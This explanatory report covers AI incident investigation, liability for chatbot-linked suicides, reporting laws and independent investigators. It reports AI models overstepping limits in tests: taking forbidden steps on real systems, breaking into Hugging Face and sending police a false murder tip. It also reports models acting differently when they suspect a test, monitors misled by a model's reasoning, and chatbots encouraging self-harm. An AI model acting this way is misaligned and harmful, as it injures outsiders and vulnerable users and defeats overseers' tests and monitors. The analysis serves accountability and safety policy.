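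Investigators reran one point in the most serious incident with added signs that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took the forbidden step in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live stopped the model from ever taking that step, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of reruns. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came last, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

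The same method produced a different result for another model, which attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a third incident, the model had stopped by itself after identifying the target as real. It carried on in most reruns, so someone who read only the original log might have thought the model safer than it was.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. The partner's mistake and the models' behaviour were therefore both causes, as the sensor and MCAS were on the 737 MAX. Isolating future tests would prevent these incidents from happening again, but the models would still behave badly wherever another barrier failed.

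### Where rerunning fails

*ReplayRCA* depends on a test environment that responds identically every time. A real website changes, and an investigator cannot attack it again to see what happens. Anthropic therefore had another Claude model invent the outside systems' replies. This may affect the result, because a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. In a full simulation of the worst incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the original model. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

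Rare failures are also hard to study. If an agent deletes records once in 10,000 tasks, 10,000 complete reruns will produce one deletion on average. Rerunning from just before the failure makes it more frequent, but the agent's earlier actions are then fixed, so the investigator can test only later causes.

Causes that lie in training are even harder to establish, because a proper test would require retraining the model without the suspected cause. Anthropic found no single root cause for its model's biased reasoning when it searched its training records. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that training may have rewarded some of the behaviour involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

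Investigators also need AI to read large numbers of logs, and its results can mislead them. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 logs and missed some that turned out to matter. One of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led the tool to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The method fails most completely when a person is part of the system. An investigator can rerun a chatbot's side of a conversation to measure how often it would give a dangerous answer, but cannot rerun what happened to the person who read it.

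### Chatbots and users in crisis

Since 2024, bereaved families and former users have sued chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and self-harm. They usually allege a defective design, such as a chatbot that agreed with whatever the user said, encouraged dependence or did not stop when someone was in danger. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother who blames the product's design for her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, the claimant says that missing safeguards let the chatbot deepen his delusions and encourage a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, reports that it filed three more claims against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

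The companies have several defences. When the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025, it replied that their son had misused ChatGPT by breaking terms that required parental consent for under-18s and forbade users to bypass its safety measures. It also said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before using it. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions.

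The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is serious because it bears on whether the death would have happened anyway. The misuse defence is weaker because a maker must allow for misuse it can foresee. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its more than 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is over a million people a week. The parents also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, the company had a warning much like the 23 strikeouts Tesla recorded for George McGee.

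In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida partly sided with a mother who sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let the case go forward, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

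### One case in three

Statistics can show that a product is killing people without showing whom it killed. Suppose that 2 in every 100,000 people like a chatbot's users would die by suicide each year without it, and that the rate among its users is 3. Among 50 million users there would be 1,500 deaths instead of 1,000. If the chatbot never prevents a death and the users are otherwise no different from anyone else, the product accounts for

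(3 − 2) ÷ 3 = one death in three

With only the statistics as evidence, none of the 1,500 families would meet a civil court's more-likely-than-not test, although 500 of them are right. A typical family could win this way only if the rate among users exceeded 4 per 100,000, twice the normal rate. A regulator can act on the total without knowing which deaths were extra. A safeguard that prevented half of the extra deaths would save 250 people a year.

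Evidence from the logs can change a family's chances. Suppose the chatbot had encouraged self-harm in 600 of the 1,500 cases, and only 200 of those 600 people would have died without it.

| Group | Deaths | Deaths expected without the chatbot | Share due to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs show encouragement | 600 | 200 | 67% |
| Logs show none | 900 | 800 | 11% |
| All | 1,500 | 1,000 | 33% |

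The first group would now win, and the second would have almost no case. Access to the logs can therefore decide a claim even if nobody disputes the statistics. A court that required proof of a doubled risk and ignored the logs would turn away families who were probably right.

The one-in-three figure also depends on the assumption that the chatbot saves nobody. Some lonely people may be alive because they could talk to it at night. If the chatbot prevented 500 of the 1,000 expected deaths and caused 1,000 others, there would still be 1,500 deaths, but the chatbot would have caused two in three of them. A ban would prevent those 1,000 deaths but allow the 500 that the chatbot had prevented, so a regulator would have good reason to prefer a targeted safeguard.

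Death rates among chatbot users and non-users are hard to compare. People in distress may turn to chatbots more than others do, which would raise the rate among users even if chatbots were harmless. Tesla's safety figures had a similar flaw, because drivers chose where to switch Autopilot on. The groups also have to be very large. With a million people in each, a difference of about 20 deaths versus 30 could easily be due to chance. With ten million in each, the difference would be about 200 versus 300, which chance could not explain. Companies know who their users are and health authorities know who has died, so neither can make the comparison alone.

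### Laws that came before the verdicts

Legislators acted before this evidence was available. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires operators to remind known minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and it lets injured people sue. The California law took effect 22 months after the death in the Florida case and before any jury had decided a case of this kind.

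Few people would oppose a crisis referral, whatever they thought had caused a particular death. A stricter California bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless, among other conditions, the chatbots could not foreseeably encourage self-harm. The governor vetoed it the day he signed SB 243, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. He objected to the breadth of the remedy, so a verdict on one death would probably not have changed the outcome.

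OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products while contesting the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had also ordered seven companies to explain how they measured the effects of companion chatbots on children. The lawsuits probably sped up the product changes, although the companies also faced publicity and the threat of legislation at the time.

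### Agents on other people's systems

The disputes over AI agents in 2026 concern much less harm, and the companies admit most of the facts. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during internal tests. In one test, a model told to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police system had marked the tip as spam.

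Anthropic was the developer, the deployer and in effect the user of the model that sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, so it had nobody else to blame. The model sent the tip on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. This works like an interim measure, but the company imposed it on itself and can end it at any time.

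American authorities have used general powers to gather evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency can investigate unfair or deceptive practices without first showing that a model caused harm.

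In Europe the argument is about whether the law applies at all. The European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The companies volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations might open that month or in January, and that the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

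The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, reported that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a closed test. The companies can argue with some force that the exemption covers such an escape, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does deliberately to collect data. However, Constantin notes that companies with the most powerful models have a legal duty to assess and limit the dangers. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of that risk assessment.

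Eighteen weeks after the talks became public, the Commission had imposed no binding measure. Disagreement about the cause can explain little of this, since both companies had published accounts of what went wrong. Doubt about the Commission's legal powers is a better explanation, which fits the third view. But 18 weeks is not long for a first case under a new law, and the Commission was waiting for the companies' answers.

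### When a company has to report

Reporting laws could help authorities learn of incidents sooner, but most require someone to judge the cause first. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, must report a serious incident once they have established a causal link with their system or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, they need only suspect a link.

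California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover developers of the most powerful models, which New York defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws use the term "critical safety incident", which includes the loss of control or theft of a model when it leads to death or injury. The term also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, even if no one is injured, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

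| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link between a high-risk system and serious harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for the widest disruption | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
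| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 but left the duties for the largest models unchanged, according to National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that some serious-incident reports will now go to the AI Office. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

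Hardly any of the incidents described here would clearly have required a report. The false murder tip injured nobody and came from a system that is not high-risk. The break-ins caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot might count as a serious incident under the EU's rules for the largest models, but the company would first have to accept that its product had at least indirectly led to the death.

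A reporting duty can avoid this problem if it is triggered by an observable event. NHTSA, for example, requires reports of serious crashes that happen with driver assistance on, whoever caused them. A chatbot rule might similarly require a report when a company learns that a user died within a month of a conversation its systems had flagged for self-harm. Most of these reports would concern deaths that the chatbot did not cause, and they would contain very private material. But a regulator could use them to estimate rates like the 2 and 3 per 100,000 in the example.

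Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found one of its break-ins, which dated from January 2026, only in August, and then widened its search to 481 million logs. A company that searched less would have had less to report. The public will learn little from the reports, because New York exempts them from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Tesla's crash reports have the same drawback because they are redacted.

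*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for reporting laws, but a report contains only the company's account of the cause.

### An independent investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, on the model of bodies such as the NTSB, which keep the search for causes apart from blame. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out what an investigator of AI agents would need:

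- complete logs, including the model's written reasoning and what its tools sent back
- a record of recent changes to the model and the software around it
- for the gravest incidents, secure access to the same model version, to rerun what happened

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, suggests that insurers should press for similarly full reports. It points out that an explanation such as "the chatbot hallucinated" hides causes that need different remedies, such as poisoned training data and a badly written instruction.

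Outsiders already investigate AI incidents, but only when companies invite them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices before reporting on the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate its incidents, at first for eight weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and share its main conclusions freely. An investigator with legal powers could see the evidence without the company's consent and decide what to publish.

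Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help competitors, which is also an argument against giving a public body wide powers to investigate. Logs of a break-in might also teach others how to carry one out, and chat logs can contain people's most private thoughts. Air accident investigators publish their analysis of comparable material but withhold the cockpit recordings, so the need for secrecy can limit what investigators publish without preventing the investigation.

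The number of incidents is a harder problem. Airliner crashes are rare enough to investigate one by one, whereas a chatbot company may see over a million users in crisis every week. An investigator would have to choose a few deaths or break-ins to study closely and use statistics for the rest. Few people outside the AI companies have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for those companies or hope to.

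Another objection is that investigations are too slow. An air accident report often takes a year, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model twice. The findings would still matter if the cause lay in training methods or test procedures that the company kept using, but less so if it was a quirk of one version.

An investigator without enforcement powers may also achieve little. Tesla had not answered the NTSB's 2017 recommendations 29 months later. Giving the investigator power to impose penalties would be a poor solution, since companies would then have reason to tell it less. Aviation leaves enforcement to a separate regulator, but in most countries no regulator has that kind of authority over AI models.

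Some of the benefit does not require a new body. Article 73 already requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar duty for chatbots and agents, with a longer minimum period for keeping logs, would preserve the evidence until somebody had the power to examine it.
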